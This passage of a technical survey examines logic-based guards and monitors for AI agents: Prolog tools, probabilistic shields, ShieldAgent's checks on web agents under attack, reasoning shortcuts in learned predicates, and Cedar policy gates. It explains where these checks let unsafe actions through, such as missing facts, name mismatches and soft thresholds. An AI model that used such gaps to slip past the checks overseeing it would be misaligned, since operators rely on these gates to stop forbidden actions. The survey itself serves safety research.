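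| Checker that rejects without explaining | 0.0% | 63.4% | 15.9% | 33.0% |
| Step-by-step planner with one report from the checker | 0.0% | 76.8% | 10.1% | 14.4% |
| Full VIRF | 0.0% | 77.3% | 12.1% | 20.2% |

VIRF needed 1.1 rounds of correction on average for the safe tasks it completed. The explanations helped, because the planner gave up on far more safe tasks when the checker rejected its plans without explaining why. A single report worked about as well as the full loop, so most of the benefit seems to come from the first explanation.

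The 0% applies to this planner and set of tasks, and doesn't guarantee that the checker catches every hazard. With Qwen-72B, a weaker planner, 1.3% of VIRF's final plans contained an unsafe action. Even with Gemini, VIRF went ahead with 12.1% of the tasks it should have refused, though none of the resulting plans contained an action counted as unsafe.

The result also depends heavily on the hand-written rules. With only the 92 rules that a language model drafted from safety documents and experts approved, 11.0% of plans were hazardous, almost as many as without a checker. Only 1.0% were hazardous when the checker used just the hand-written rules. Four of those rules ban throwing, dropping, breaking or dirtying anything, and these four verbs account for about 45% of the benchmark's hazards. Wu and colleagues describe the hand-written rules as general common sense, but the rules fit this benchmark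 unusually well.

Before the trial, a person corrected the facts about each kitchen to separate reasoning errors from perception errors. The main results therefore can't show whether an open-world checker handles missing facts better, which was the reason for choosing one.

### Letting a language model call Prolog

Another approach is to have the model translate a problem into rules and let a logic engine do the reasoning. *PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that gives language-model agents access to SWI-Prolog, a widely used Prolog system. The server uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Each agent loads a program into its own Prolog process, which keeps the rules and facts between calls. The agent can then run queries, inspect or replace a predicate, and request a proof tree.

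If a violation query times out or exceeds the depth limit, the server reports this separately from a failure, so an agent can distinguish an unfinished search from a "no". SWI-Prolog raises an error if a program uses a predicate that has no facts or rules, unless the author declares it "dynamic", in which case the query fails. That error can expose a misspelt name or a table that never loaded. Mensfelt and colleagues instruct the model to add the declaration for predicates that appear only under "not", which suits their puzzles because each one comes with all its facts. In an audit, adding it would amount to claiming that a table with no loaded facts is really empty.

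Tests of the method used PARARULE-Plus, a collection of artificial puzzles with facts and rules about people and animals. The task in each puzzle is to decide whether a statement is true or false.

| System | 400 general puzzles | 200 puzzles with difficult negation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct answer | 98.8% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended reasoning | 100% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Prolog | 100% | 100% |
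| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 76.2% | not tested |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 99.8% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 with Prolog | 100% | 99% |

Prolog made the biggest difference for GPT-4.1, the weakest model when working alone. On the difficult puzzles, GPT-4.1 with Prolog took 3.1 seconds per puzzle, while o4-mini took 11.9. But the correct answer to all 200 of these puzzles is "false", so a program that always answered "false" would have scored 100%.

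### When "not" applies only to the initial facts

The difficult puzzles depend on the benchmark's unusual treatment of negation. A negated condition in a rule is satisfied if the statement is missing from the *initial* facts, even if the rules derive it. In the question, "not" has its ordinary closed-world meaning and takes derived statements into account.

Two rules about suppliers show the difference:

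```
blocked(S) :- sanctioned(S).
cleared(S) :- supplier(S), not blocked(S).

supplier(acme).    sanctioned(acme).
```

| Reading of "not" | `blocked(acme)` | `cleared(acme)` |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negation as failure | true | false |
| Initial facts only | true | true |

Under the ordinary reading, the first rule derives that acme is blocked, so the second doesn't clear it. Under the initial-facts reading, the second rule checks only the two recorded facts. Neither is `blocked(acme)`, so the second rule clears acme even though the first blocks it.

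This reading has a technical advantage, because negated conditions can't create a loop. It gives a definite but unhelpful result for the earlier circular rules on releasing and holding an invoice, since both conclusions follow. But it would make the payment agent's gate useless. The gate relies on `not violation(S,I)`, and violations are always derived and never recorded, so it would send every payment, including those for which the engine had just derived a violation.

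Mensfelt and colleagues make Prolog follow the benchmark's rule by recording each fact twice, for example as `sanctioned(acme)` and `initially(sanctioned,acme)`. Every negated condition then tests the `initially` version. The translation instructions explain this to the model with examples and allow no exceptions.

The models that worked without Prolog also received an explanation of the rule, but they sometimes used the ordinary reading instead. In one puzzle, Charlie is smart if he is kind, and kind if he is not dull. The initial facts don't list him as dull, so the benchmark's answer is that he is smart. But o4-mini used other rules to derive that he is dull, and answered "false". As in ClosureBench, the model treated missing information differently from the way it was told to.

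With Prolog, the model has to get the reading right only once, in the translation, and a person can check the program. In this experiment, the researchers had already chosen the reading and specified how to encode it. Company policies seldom specify how to read "not", so the translator would have to guess, and the engine would apply a wrong guess to every case. PARARULE-Plus has no "unknown" answers, and ClosureBench didn't include a model that could call a solver, so neither experiment tested whether a model can correctly translate a policy in which some predicates are complete and others are open.

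## Experiments: noisy facts, learned predicates and learned rules

The facts in ClosureBench and PARARULE-Plus were correct, and the only difficulty was how to treat missing facts. Real records also contain errors. A trained model may supply some of the facts or write some of the rules, and the result of a violation query then depends on how often that model is wrong.

### How errors spread through a proof

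The proof of the payment agent's violation uses six facts. If each fact independently has a 95% chance of being in the records, all six are there with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.735. The query therefore misses a real violation about 26.5% of the time.

Some of these misses do no harm, because the rules also need three of the facts (the invoice, the signature and kim's position as a manager) to entail the payment.

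| Facts in the records | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.735 | The gate finds the violation |
| The three payment facts, but not all three ownership and sanctions facts | 0.122 | Delta gets the money and the gate finds nothing |
| Not all three payment facts | 0.143 | The rules don't entail a payment |

Of the payments that the rules entail, the gate wrongly clears 0.122 / 0.857, or one in seven. That share would rise to 26.5% with five holdings between acme and the supplier instead of two. The 95% is an average over all holdings, and sanctioned owners have more reason than others to keep theirs out of the records. If each of the two holdings had a 50% chance of being recorded, the gate would catch fewer than a quarter of these payments.

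The calculation assumes independent errors. Dix and colleagues let the person writing an agent's rules state how uncertain conditions depend on each other, because this dependence affects the probability that they all hold. If nothing is known about the dependence, the probability that all six facts are present could be from 0.70, if no two are ever missing together, to 0.95, if all six are always missing together.

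Correlated errors can therefore make a long proof more reliable, but they make a backup source less useful. If two registries each miss 5% of holdings independently, only 0.25% are missing from both. If they copy the same filings, 5% are still missing from both.

False facts cause false alarms, which can outnumber the real ones. Suppose a company has 10,000 suppliers with approved invoices, a sanctioned party controls five of them, and errors in the records link one in every thousand of the others to such a party. The gate finds about four of the five real cases and raises about ten false alarms. Recursion can also spread a single error widely. If a clerk wrongly enters acme as the owner of a group with 40 subsidiaries, the rules derive a violation for every subsidiary that sends an approved invoice. The proof trees help because they all contain the same false fact, which a reviewer has to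 correct only once.

### One company under two names

A query can fail even when every fact is present and true. Suppose the registry lists delta's parent as `birch_ltd`, while the clerk who entered acme's stake wrote `birch`:

```
owns(acme,birch).    owns(birch_ltd,delta).
```

Exact unification treats the two names as different companies, so the proof of the violation fails and delta gets paid. In the original proof, i7, kim, delta, birch and acme each appear in two facts, and the name must match in both. If each of these five pairs matches with probability 0.95, the chance of finding the violation falls from 0.735 to 0.95¹¹, or about 0.57. A mismatch on i7 or kim also stops the payment, but a mismatch on any of the three companies hides the violation and lets the payment through.

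Declaring the records complete makes this worse. Somebody could check the company's files, find no shareholder of `birch_ltd` missing, and declare the list complete, even though acme's stake is filed under the other name. The verdict would then change from "unknown" to "refuted".

Official registration numbers avoid the problem where they exist. Otherwise the company can record which names belong together and let the rules use that:

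```
same(birch,birch_ltd).
controls(A,C) :- owns(A,B), same(B,D), controls(D,C).
```

But the `same` table can also contain errors. A missing entry makes the check miss a violation, and a false entry, such as one linking birch to an unrelated bakery of the same name, causes false alarms. If a trained model decides which names match, `same` is a learned predicate.

### Attaching probabilities to facts

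ProbLog, which De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen introduced in 2007, extends Prolog with facts that have probabilities. Suppose the payment facts are certain, but the company has doubts about the rest, including a rumour that acme also owns part of delta directly:

```
0.9::owns(acme,birch).    0.8::owns(birch,delta).
0.3::owns(acme,delta).    0.95::sanctioned(acme).
```

Each such fact is independently true or false (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, *DeepProbLog*, 2018). The four facts give 16 possible worlds, and the probability of a query is the total probability of the worlds in which it follows from the rules.

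Here acme controls delta through birch with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and directly with probability 0.3. Adding these double-counts the worlds where both routes exist and gives an impossible probability of 1.02. The probability that neither route exists is 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.196, so acme controls delta with probability 0.804. The probability of a violation is therefore 0.804 × 0.95, or about 0.764.

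ProbLog avoids double counting by turning the relevant rules into a logical formula and compiling the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Computing the answer then takes time proportional to the circuit's size, which can be very large. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) describes the same semantics by treating a ProbLog program as a probability distribution over ordinary logic programs, each with a different selection of the original clauses. A company can therefore give a doubtful rule a probability as well.

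DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply the probabilities. Given a scanned invoice, a network might output 0.97 for `signed(i7,kim)`, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. The network can also learn from the final answers alone. In one of Manhaeve and colleagues' examples, a player tosses two coins, draws a ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin lands heads. The network receives pictures of the coins, but the training data record only whether the player won, not how each coin landed. Because the circuit consists of sums and products, the system can calculate how much a small change in each of the network's outputs would change the probability of a win, and it uses this to adjust the network.

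### What a threshold does

An ordinary proof shows that a violation follows from the records, but a probability of 0.764 doesn't establish that there is one, so somebody has to weigh the costs and choose the probability above which the gate blocks a payment. If a breach costs $1 million and wrongly holding a payment costs $500, blocking has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of a breach exceeds about 0.0005. A company that blocked only payments above 0.5 would let through payments with expected losses of up to $500,000 each.

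It also matters whether the threshold is applied to each fact or to the query's probability. A designer might round each fact to true or false and then run an ordinary query. Suppose ten sanctioned parties might each own delta, independently and with probability 0.2. Rounding makes all ten facts false, so the query finds nothing, although the probability that at least one of them owns delta is 0.89. Rounding can also make a conclusion look more certain than it is. If a proof needs six independent facts, each with probability 0.85, rounding makes them all true, but the probability that they are all true is only 0.38.

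These figures are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. A network's output of 0.97 is a score, and figures calculated from it mean little unless someone has checked that the network is right about 97% of the time when it gives that score.

### Shields for agents that learn by trial and error

A shield is a gate for a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A conventional shield rejects unsafe actions. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) instead uses ProbLog to calculate the probability that each action is safe. It multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

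This makes unsafe actions less likely but doesn't rule them out. Suppose a payment agent would pay delta with probability 0.8 and hold the invoice with probability 0.2. Paying is safe with probability 0.236, from the example above, and holding is always safe. Multiplying each action's probability by its probability of being safe gives 0.189 for paying and 0.2 for holding, so after rescaling the agent still pays 49% of the time. Yang and colleagues add a penalty during training that pushes the agent further towards safe actions, but a company that wants to stop such payments still needs a gate that blocks them.

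The experiments tested the method on three simple video games and counted violations during 600,000 steps of training. The conventional shield needed yes-or-no inputs, so it received rounded sensor readings.

| Sensors | Fewer violations than with no shield | Fewer violations than with the conventional shield |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 51.3% | 24.5% |
| Perfect | 50.2% | 25.7% |

Yang and colleagues' shield had just as large an advantage with perfect sensors as with noisy ones. They argue that rounding noisy readings harms safety, but rounding doesn't change perfect readings, so it can't be the main explanation for the advantage. A more likely explanation, which they also discuss, is that an agent behind a conventional shield never finds out which actions the shield rejected, so it learns as if it had chosen its actions freely.

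The car-racing game shows that a shield that lacks a relevant fact can make an agent less safe. The sensors detected grass next to the track but not the car's momentum. Even with perfect readings, the agent with the conventional shield drove onto the grass 18% more often than the agent with no shield.

Looking further ahead reduces violations but quickly requires much more computation. In the Pacman game, extending the safety rules from one step to three reduced the normalised violation count from 0.82 to 0.57 and increased the circuit from 116 to 8,246 elements. At four steps, the circuit had 373,676 elements and a single evaluation took 27 seconds.

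*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training a second model to estimate whether a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, will stay safe. The paper tests this method on two simulated city maps. On one, the agent has a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move instead of making the one it chose. The ProbLog rules treat stopping as always safe, but on this map an agent that brakes next to a pedestrian may keep moving. Compared with a shield that looks one step ahead, the new method reduced violations by 75% when the estimator learned alongside the agent, and by 98% when the estimator was trained separately beforehand.

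The estimator is a learned predicate, and its accuracy isn't guaranteed in situations unlike those in its training data. Ascari and colleagues also assumed noise-free sensors, so their experiment doesn't show how the method performs when facts are false or missing.

### ShieldAgent and rules with weights

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) combines weighted rules with facts that come from models to check the actions of language-model agents. GPT-4o first turns policy documents into logical rules, which people may correct. When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent looks up the rules for that type of action and uses language models and other tools to decide whether each condition is true. It then compares how probable the situation is with and without the action. Each rule has a learned weight, and the more weight the broken rules carry, the less probable the situation is.

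A broken rule therefore doesn't always lead to a refusal. If an action breaks only one rule, with a weight of 2, the probability with the action is 0.76 lower than without it. If the weight is 0.1, the difference is only 0.05, and an operator who tolerates differences of up to 0.1 would allow the action. Chen and colleagues chose weights because some of the extracted rules may be wrong, and enforcing them all strictly would block too much. But a rule that seldom matters in the training data could get a low weight even if breaking it would be disastrous.

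ShieldAgent was tested on about 3,000 recorded runs of web agents, many of them under attack. The table averages the results for two types of attack.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Safe runs flagged as unsafe | Broken rules identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy in its prompt | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o checking one rule at a time | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% |
| GuardAgent, an earlier system | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% |
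| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% |

As the first two rows show, checking each rule separately finds more than twice as many of the broken rules but also more than doubles the false alarms, because every extra check is another chance for the model to make a mistake.

ShieldAgent did less well when it had to guide a working agent. Averaged over six websites, 45% of the tasks the agent completed without a guard complied with the policy, and ShieldAgent raised this to 64%. On the software site GitLab, the figure rose from 23% to 51%, so almost half of the completed tasks still broke a rule. Chen and colleagues don't report how many tasks the agent completed in these tests, so it is unclear how much ShieldAgent hindered legitimate work. FORGE's guarantee applies only if the facts describe events faithfully, and ShieldAgent has no similar guarantee because models decide many of its facts.

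### When similar names count as a match

Another way to deal with `birch` and `birch_ltd` is to relax unification. The neural theorem provers that Tim Rocktäschel and Sebastian Riedel developed in 2017 learn a vector, or list of numbers, for each constant and predicate. Two symbols match with a score between 0 and 1, and closer vectors give a higher score. A proof's score is its lowest match score, and a query's score is that of its best proof.

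If `birch` and `birch_ltd` match with a score of 0.93, the prover finds the violation that exact unification missed. But it can also match `sanctioned(birch)` with `sanctioned(acme)` at a score of, say, 0.4. Any two symbols match to some degree, so almost every query has some proof, and the prover returns a low score instead of a clear failure.

The method is therefore not sound in the ordinary sense, because a proof can succeed even when the rule base doesn't entail its conclusion. A proof shows only that the conclusion would hold if the matched symbols meant the same thing. An auditor can work with this if the system lists each soft match in the proof tree as an extra assumption, such as "birch and birch_ltd are the same company", and a person can check it. Matches between predicates need even more care, because words used in similar contexts can have similar vectors but opposite meanings.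 A prover that confused `licensed` with `sanctioned`, for example, would be dangerous.

The score isn't a probability either. A proof with six matches at 0.9 each scores 0.9, but if each match had an independent 0.9 probability of being correct, the probability that all six were correct would be about 0.53. DeepProbLog avoids these problems by keeping unification exact and using neural networks only to assign probabilities to facts.

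### Rules that hold while the predicates mean something else

A learned predicate can be wrong without the system's final decisions showing it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case in which a system makes accurate decisions that fit its rules, but its predicates don't have their intended meaning.

The main example is a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. The network learns both predicates from pictures labelled only "stop" or "go". It could report every pedestrian as a red light.

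| On the road | Network's report | Decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | go | go |
| Red light | red light | stop | stop |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | stop |
| Both | red light | stop | stop |

The decisions are all correct, so neither training nor testing on decisions can reveal the mistake, even with pictures of every possible situation. An audit that searches for cases in which the car drives on although `pedestrian` is true would also miss it, because the network never reports a pedestrian. If somebody later adds a rule that lets an ambulance pass red lights in an emergency, the same network will drive at people on the road.

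Adding handwritten digits is another standard test, and one where the possible shortcuts can be counted. The network sees pairs of digits and learns only from their sums. Suppose the training data are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six pairs add up to 5, so 60 readings of the four symbols fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. It would get both sums right but answer 7 for 4 + 2.

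Adding 4 + 3 = 7 to the data leaves six possible readings, and also adding 4 + 4 = 8 leaves only the correct one. The choice of examples matters more than their number, since a million more pictures of 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 would not have ruled out any readings. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies when a set of constraints allows only one reading. It traces shortcuts to symmetries, including constraints that split into unconnected groups, as 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 do.

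*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a cruder shortcut, in which a model can satisfy "if P then Q" by always answering "not P". If a payment system's main training signal is the rule "if a supplier is under sanctions, hold the invoice", a network that never reports sanctions will always satisfy it.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that shortcuts are unintended optimal solutions of the training problem. If two descriptions of a picture lead to the same decision, a network that gives the wrong one does just as well in training as one that gives the right one, so further training does not push the network towards the right description.

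In experiments, how well a system makes decisions can differ greatly from how well its predicates match their intended meanings. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) measured this match using the F1 score. A standard DeepProbLog system scored 4% on a digit task and 25% on a task about patterns of shapes. A redesigned system that had one labelled example of each concept scored 96% and 94% on the same tasks.

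These tasks are artificial, and Marconato and colleagues concede in their review that it is hard to say how often shortcuts occur in real applications. Shortcuts also do no harm if a company cares only about the final decisions and never changes the rules. But an audit depends on what the predicates mean, so the auditor should test each learned predicate directly, for example by having people label a random sample of 300 recent pictures. If the network makes no mistakes on the sample, its true error rate is probably below 1%.

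### Learning rules from incomplete records

Programs can also learn the rules. A rule learner needs examples of what is true and what is false, but databases seldom record what is false. The simplest solution is to treat every unrecorded statement as false, which is the closed-world assumption again.

Suppose a learner considers the rule that a subsidiary is based in the same country as its parent:

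```
based_in(C,X) :- owns(P,C), based_in(P,X).
```

The rule predicts a country for each of 100 subsidiaries. The records confirm 40 of the predictions, give a different country for 10 subsidiaries, and give no country for the other 50. Under the closed-world assumption, the rule is right in 40 of the 100 cases.

AMIE, a rule learner that Luis Galárraga and colleagues published in 2013, uses the partial completeness assumption described earlier, so it counts a prediction as wrong only if the records give a different country for the same subsidiary. This excludes the 50 companies with no recorded country, and the rule is right in 40 of the other 50 cases, or 80%. The true figure for all 100 could be between 40% and 90%. AMIE's estimate is accurate if the 50 excluded companies resemble the others, but companies that don't disclose where they are based may well be unusual.

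Learning a prohibition from past behaviour has a similar problem. If an agent has never paid a supplier in Norway, a learner that treats missing payments as negative examples may conclude that such payments are forbidden. The learner can also make the opposite error, because it will treat undetected violations as examples of permitted payments.

### Learners that tolerate noise

Early rule learners usually looked for rules that fitted every example, so one mislabelled invoice could spoil the result. Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette's differentiable learner (2018) instead reduces the overall error gradually, as neural-network training does. Céline Hocquette and colleagues' method (2024) minimises the size of the rules plus the number of examples they misclassify.

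That method can discard exactly the rules that an audit needs. Suppose a learner studies the company's past decisions and finds that the agent pays an invoice if a manager has signed it. This rule has three atoms. It is wrong about three invoices that the compliance department rejected because a sanctioned party controlled the supplier, so its total cost is 3 + 3 = 6. To get those right, the learner would have to add a condition to the rule and write a second rule such as this one:

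```
blocked(I) :- invoice(I,S), controls(P,S), sanctioned(P).
```

That adds five atoms and gives a total penalty of 8, so the learner keeps the simpler rule and treats the three rejections as noise. It would adopt the prohibition only after more than five rejections. Giving errors on rejected invoices more weight would help, but someone has to know in advance which errors matter. Prohibitions about rare, serious events are therefore better written by hand.

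### Whether extracted rules predict a model's behaviour

Rules extracted from a neural network usually match its behaviour closely but not exactly, as the earlier evidence on *NeuroRule* and attention features showed.

Extracted rules can have a high average agreement with a model and still be wrong about forbidden actions. Suppose the rules agree with a payment model on 99% of 10,000 past decisions and disagree on the other 100. If only 20 of the decisions concerned suppliers with sanctioned owners, the disagreements could include all 20. The auditor needs the agreement rate for those 20 cases, and even perfect agreement on so few would be weak evidence. Comparing the rules with the model on many more realistic invoices from such suppliers would give a better estimate.

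Even rules that agree with the model on every decision may use predicates with the wrong meaning. The review by Marconato and colleagues describes a form of verification in which engineers translate a network and the definitions of its concepts into logic, then prove that the network meets a requirement. The definitions come from another trained model. If that model confuses pedestrians with red lights, a proof that a self-driving car always stops for pedestrians can be valid without protecting them.

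If the company runs the extracted rules in place of the network, it doesn't have to establish that the two agree, because a violation query then checks the same rules that make the decisions. But if a network still reads the invoices and supplies the facts, its errors remain. Yang and colleagues mention earlier work that translated learned policies into symbolic ones for formal verification.

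## Deployed systems: legislation, cloud access and agent tools

The experiments so far ended after a fixed set of test tasks, but organisations have to maintain their rules for years. The longest experience of doing so comes from law and cloud computing. The best-known attempt to run a law as a logic program never went into service, but its developers recorded in unusual detail where the logic did not match the text.

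### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how a group at Imperial College London turned much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog-style rules. Fariba Sadri, then a student, wrote the translation in two months in 1983 without expert legal help. It covered about 50 of the Act's 73 pages and came to about 500 rules. These didn't fit into the memory of the group's microcomputers, so the group ran a version with about 150 rules, all on acquiring citizenship.

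Section 1(1) makes a person a citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect and one of their parents was then a citizen or settled there. In the notation used for the payment agent:

```
citizen(X)     :- born_in_uk(X), born_on(X,D), in_force(D), qualifies(X,D).
qualifies(X,D) :- parent(P,X), citizen_on(P,D).
qualifies(X,D) :- parent(P,X), settled_on(P,D).
```

These rules follow the text closely, which helps a reader compare the two, but they were too simple for later sections of the Act. Section 1(3) applies only to people who are not citizens under the first two subsections, so each conclusion had to include the subsection it came from. Under section 47, a child can become legitimate when the parents marry, and the Act counts a man as the father of his legitimate children only. Whether he is a parent therefore depends on the date, which affected every rule that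 mentioned parents. Sergot and colleagues found that, once there were hundreds of rules, the difficulty of a change was "largely a matter of luck".

The program prompted the user for any fact it needed, such as a date of birth. The user could ask why it needed the fact and how it had reached a conclusion. For vague conditions, the group favoured qualified answers, such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character".

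### The abandoned baby

Negation as failure worked well for most of the Act's exceptions. It failed for section 1(2), which says that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Leaving out dates and the place of birth, a programmer might write:

```
citizen(X)     :- foundling(X), not unqualified(X).
unqualified(X) :- not qualifies(X).
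```

If nobody knows who the parents are, `qualifies(X)` fails. The second rule then makes the baby's parents unqualified, and the first rule doesn't make the baby a citizen. The Act is meant to have the opposite result.

The condition has to be `not -qualifies(X)`, so that only positive evidence against the parents counts. It has the same form as the earlier rule that treats an unlabelled bottle near a flame as suspect. Sergot and colleagues approximated this condition by asking the user for the negative facts once both parents had been identified. They also noticed that if the parents are found later and neither qualifies, the conclusion that the baby is a citizen no longer follows. The Act doesn't provide for this case, which its drafters seem not to have anticipated.

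### Writing a prohibition so that someone can break it

The Act also contains prohibitions. Section 40(5) forbids the Secretary of State to deprive a person of citizenship unless satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for that person to remain a citizen. This rule is logically equivalent to the prohibition:

```
satisfied(P) :- deprives(P).
```

It is useless for an audit. Given a record that the minister has deprived someone of citizenship, an engine would conclude that the minister must have been satisfied, and it could never find a breach. Kowalski, in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, which appeared in 1989, treats the sentence as an integrity constraint instead, meaning a statement that must remain consistent with the database. A breach then occurs when the minister deprives somebody without being satisfied, which corresponds to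 a violation query:

```
violation(P) :- deprives(P), not satisfied(P).
```

Alternatively, the programmer can add `satisfied(P)` to the conditions of every rule that permits deprivation. Some constraints can't be handled this way. Section 44(3), for example, preserves the courts' jurisdiction over disputes about rights under the Act, but no other rule in the Act concerns jurisdiction, so the programmer has no rule to add the condition to.

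Kowalski also proposed restricting negation as failure to predicates whose rules somebody has declared complete. Section 37(4) of the Act makes one such declaration. It provides that nobody can hold the status of a Commonwealth citizen or British subject except under the Act.

### What legal scholars objected to

Philip Leith fiercely criticised the Imperial College approach in the 1980s and repeated his critique in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010). One of his objections is that logicians dispute whether "if ... then" in formal logic has its everyday meaning. This matters little for the citizenship rules, because they need "if" only to draw conclusions from true conditions, and the best-known disputes concern conditionals whose condition is false. Leith also accuses the group of using counterfactuals to represent legal causation. But Sergot and colleagues treat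 counterfactuals, such as "would have become a citizen but for his having died", as a separate problem that their rules handle poorly.

His objection that judges interpret legislation in a social context is stronger. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, a 2022 assessment by a research project on computational law, makes it more specific. The program contains no case law, and it leaves vague terms to the user, although only a court or tribunal can settle their meaning authoritatively. A user who decides that Peter has good character may therefore get an answer that a court would reject.

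Sergot and colleagues had said they were not simulating legal reasoning and never intended to build a fully functional system. Kowalski and Sergot later distinguished two uses in *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990). A program with one fixed interpretation could help with routine administration, but programs for advising citizens or testing proposed laws needed to hold several conflicting interpretations.

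A company can avoid part of the problem by defining the terms in its own policy, but it can't define the terms in outside law. For example, if a statute forbids paying companies "controlled" by a sanctioned party, a court may decide that a company is controlled even if it wouldn't count as controlled under the payment agent's ownership rules.

Leith also argues that systems of this kind were hardly used. Mycin, a program that helped choose antimicrobial drugs, did well in the laboratory but went unused on hospital wards. The Nationality Act program shows that a small team could write a large rule base quickly, and that ordinary legal phrases can reverse their meaning when translated into rules. Judged by actual use, though, it isn't evidence about deployment.

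### Zelkova and the public bucket

Logical checks have reached large-scale use in cloud computing. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, write policies on who may read or change their stored data. AWS analyses these policies with Zelkova, an internal tool that its engineers described in 2018.

Zelkova translates a policy into a formula with variables for who makes a request, the action, the resource and circumstances such as the network address. The formula is true if at least one "allow" statement matches the request and no "deny" statement does. To check a claim about the policy, Zelkova negates the claim and uses a constraint solver to search for values that make both the formula and the negated claim true.

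Suppose a company wants only account 42 to read its invoice files. A clerk who wants to shut out a former supplier writes a statement that allows every account except the supplier's, account 13. The solver looks for a read request that the policy allows and that comes from an account other than 42. It might return a request from account 7, which is enough to expose the mistake. If no such request existed, the solver would have proved that no account other than 42 can read the files, which testing sample requests could not do. This problem is easier than the policy comparisons that Shmueli proved undecidable, because cloud access policies have no recursion.

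The checks mainly find access that is broader than customers expect, such as storage buckets open to the public or resources that other accounts can reach. *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*, a 2022 paper by Neha Rungta of AWS, takes its title from the company's own count of queries to its SMT solver. Many of those queries are automatic, and the figure doesn't measure how many mistakes were found. The solver also can't determine whether a finding is a mistake. A bucket of images for a public website may have the same policy as a bucket of invoices, but only the images should be public.

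### Cedar's rules for permitting and forbidding

AWS later developed Cedar, the open-source language that Mondl and colleagues used for their medical-records policy, with this kind of analysis in mind. A policy is a set of `permit` and `forbid` rules. According to Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, Cedar permits a request exactly when at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. If nothing applies, the answer is no. The payment agent's policy might look like this:

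```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource.approved };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource.supplier in Company::"acme" };
```

Here `resource` is the invoice. The operator `in` follows a hierarchy, so if the data place delta under birch and birch under acme, the second rule blocks payments to delta. Cedar also counts everything as being in itself, so the rule covers invoices from acme, which the original rules missed. The hierarchy can't contain cycles, so it can't represent birch and delta owning shares in each other.

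As with any policy that requires explicit permission, default denial doesn't stop the payment to delta if acme's stake in birch is missing from the data. Separately, if a condition reads a field that doesn't exist, it causes an error and Cedar skips the whole rule. This can let a request through if the skipped rule is a `forbid` rule, whereas skipping a `permit` rule can only lead to a denial.

A rule's author can first use the `has` operator to test whether the field exists. Cedar's validator also compares each rule with a schema, which declares the types and fields that may occur, and can reject a rule that uses an optional field without this test. Vatsa and colleagues check that the finished policy never raises an error.

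### What Cedar leaves out, and how its developers tested it

Cedar has no loops and its policies can't access files or networks, according to HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which reproduces an AWS article. Rule order doesn't affect the result. Authors can't define recursive predicates, so the ownership rules from the payment example have to become part of the data. These restrictions let Cedar's symbolic compiler translate policies into solver formulas. For the parts of the language it supports, the compiler can decide whether two policies permit the same requests, or one permits everything the other does. If not, it returns a request on which they disagree.

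A proof about a policy may not hold in practice if the program that enforces the policy has bugs. Cedar's developers therefore modeled the language in Lean, a system for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They proved, for example, that a request is denied if any `forbid` rule applies. The production code is written in Rust, so the proofs don't cover it directly. The developers compare it with the Lean model through differential testing, in which a program generates many policies and requests, runs them through both versions, and reports any difference in the results.

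The developers reported in 2024 that they found four bugs in the validator while writing the proofs, and another 21 in various parts of Cedar through differential and related tests. Those 21 bugs are a good reason to run tests as well as write proofs, though random tests can still miss a bug that occurs only with rare inputs.

### Cedar as a gate for agents

AWS now sells a Cedar-based policy check for AI agents, called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. AgentCore is a set of services for running agents, and its gateway sits between an agent and its tools. The gateway checks every request against the policies before it allows access to a tool, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Security and compliance staff can change the policies without editing the agent's code. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations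 (preview) and more* (2025) announced the preview in December 2025, and the product became generally available on 3 March 2026.

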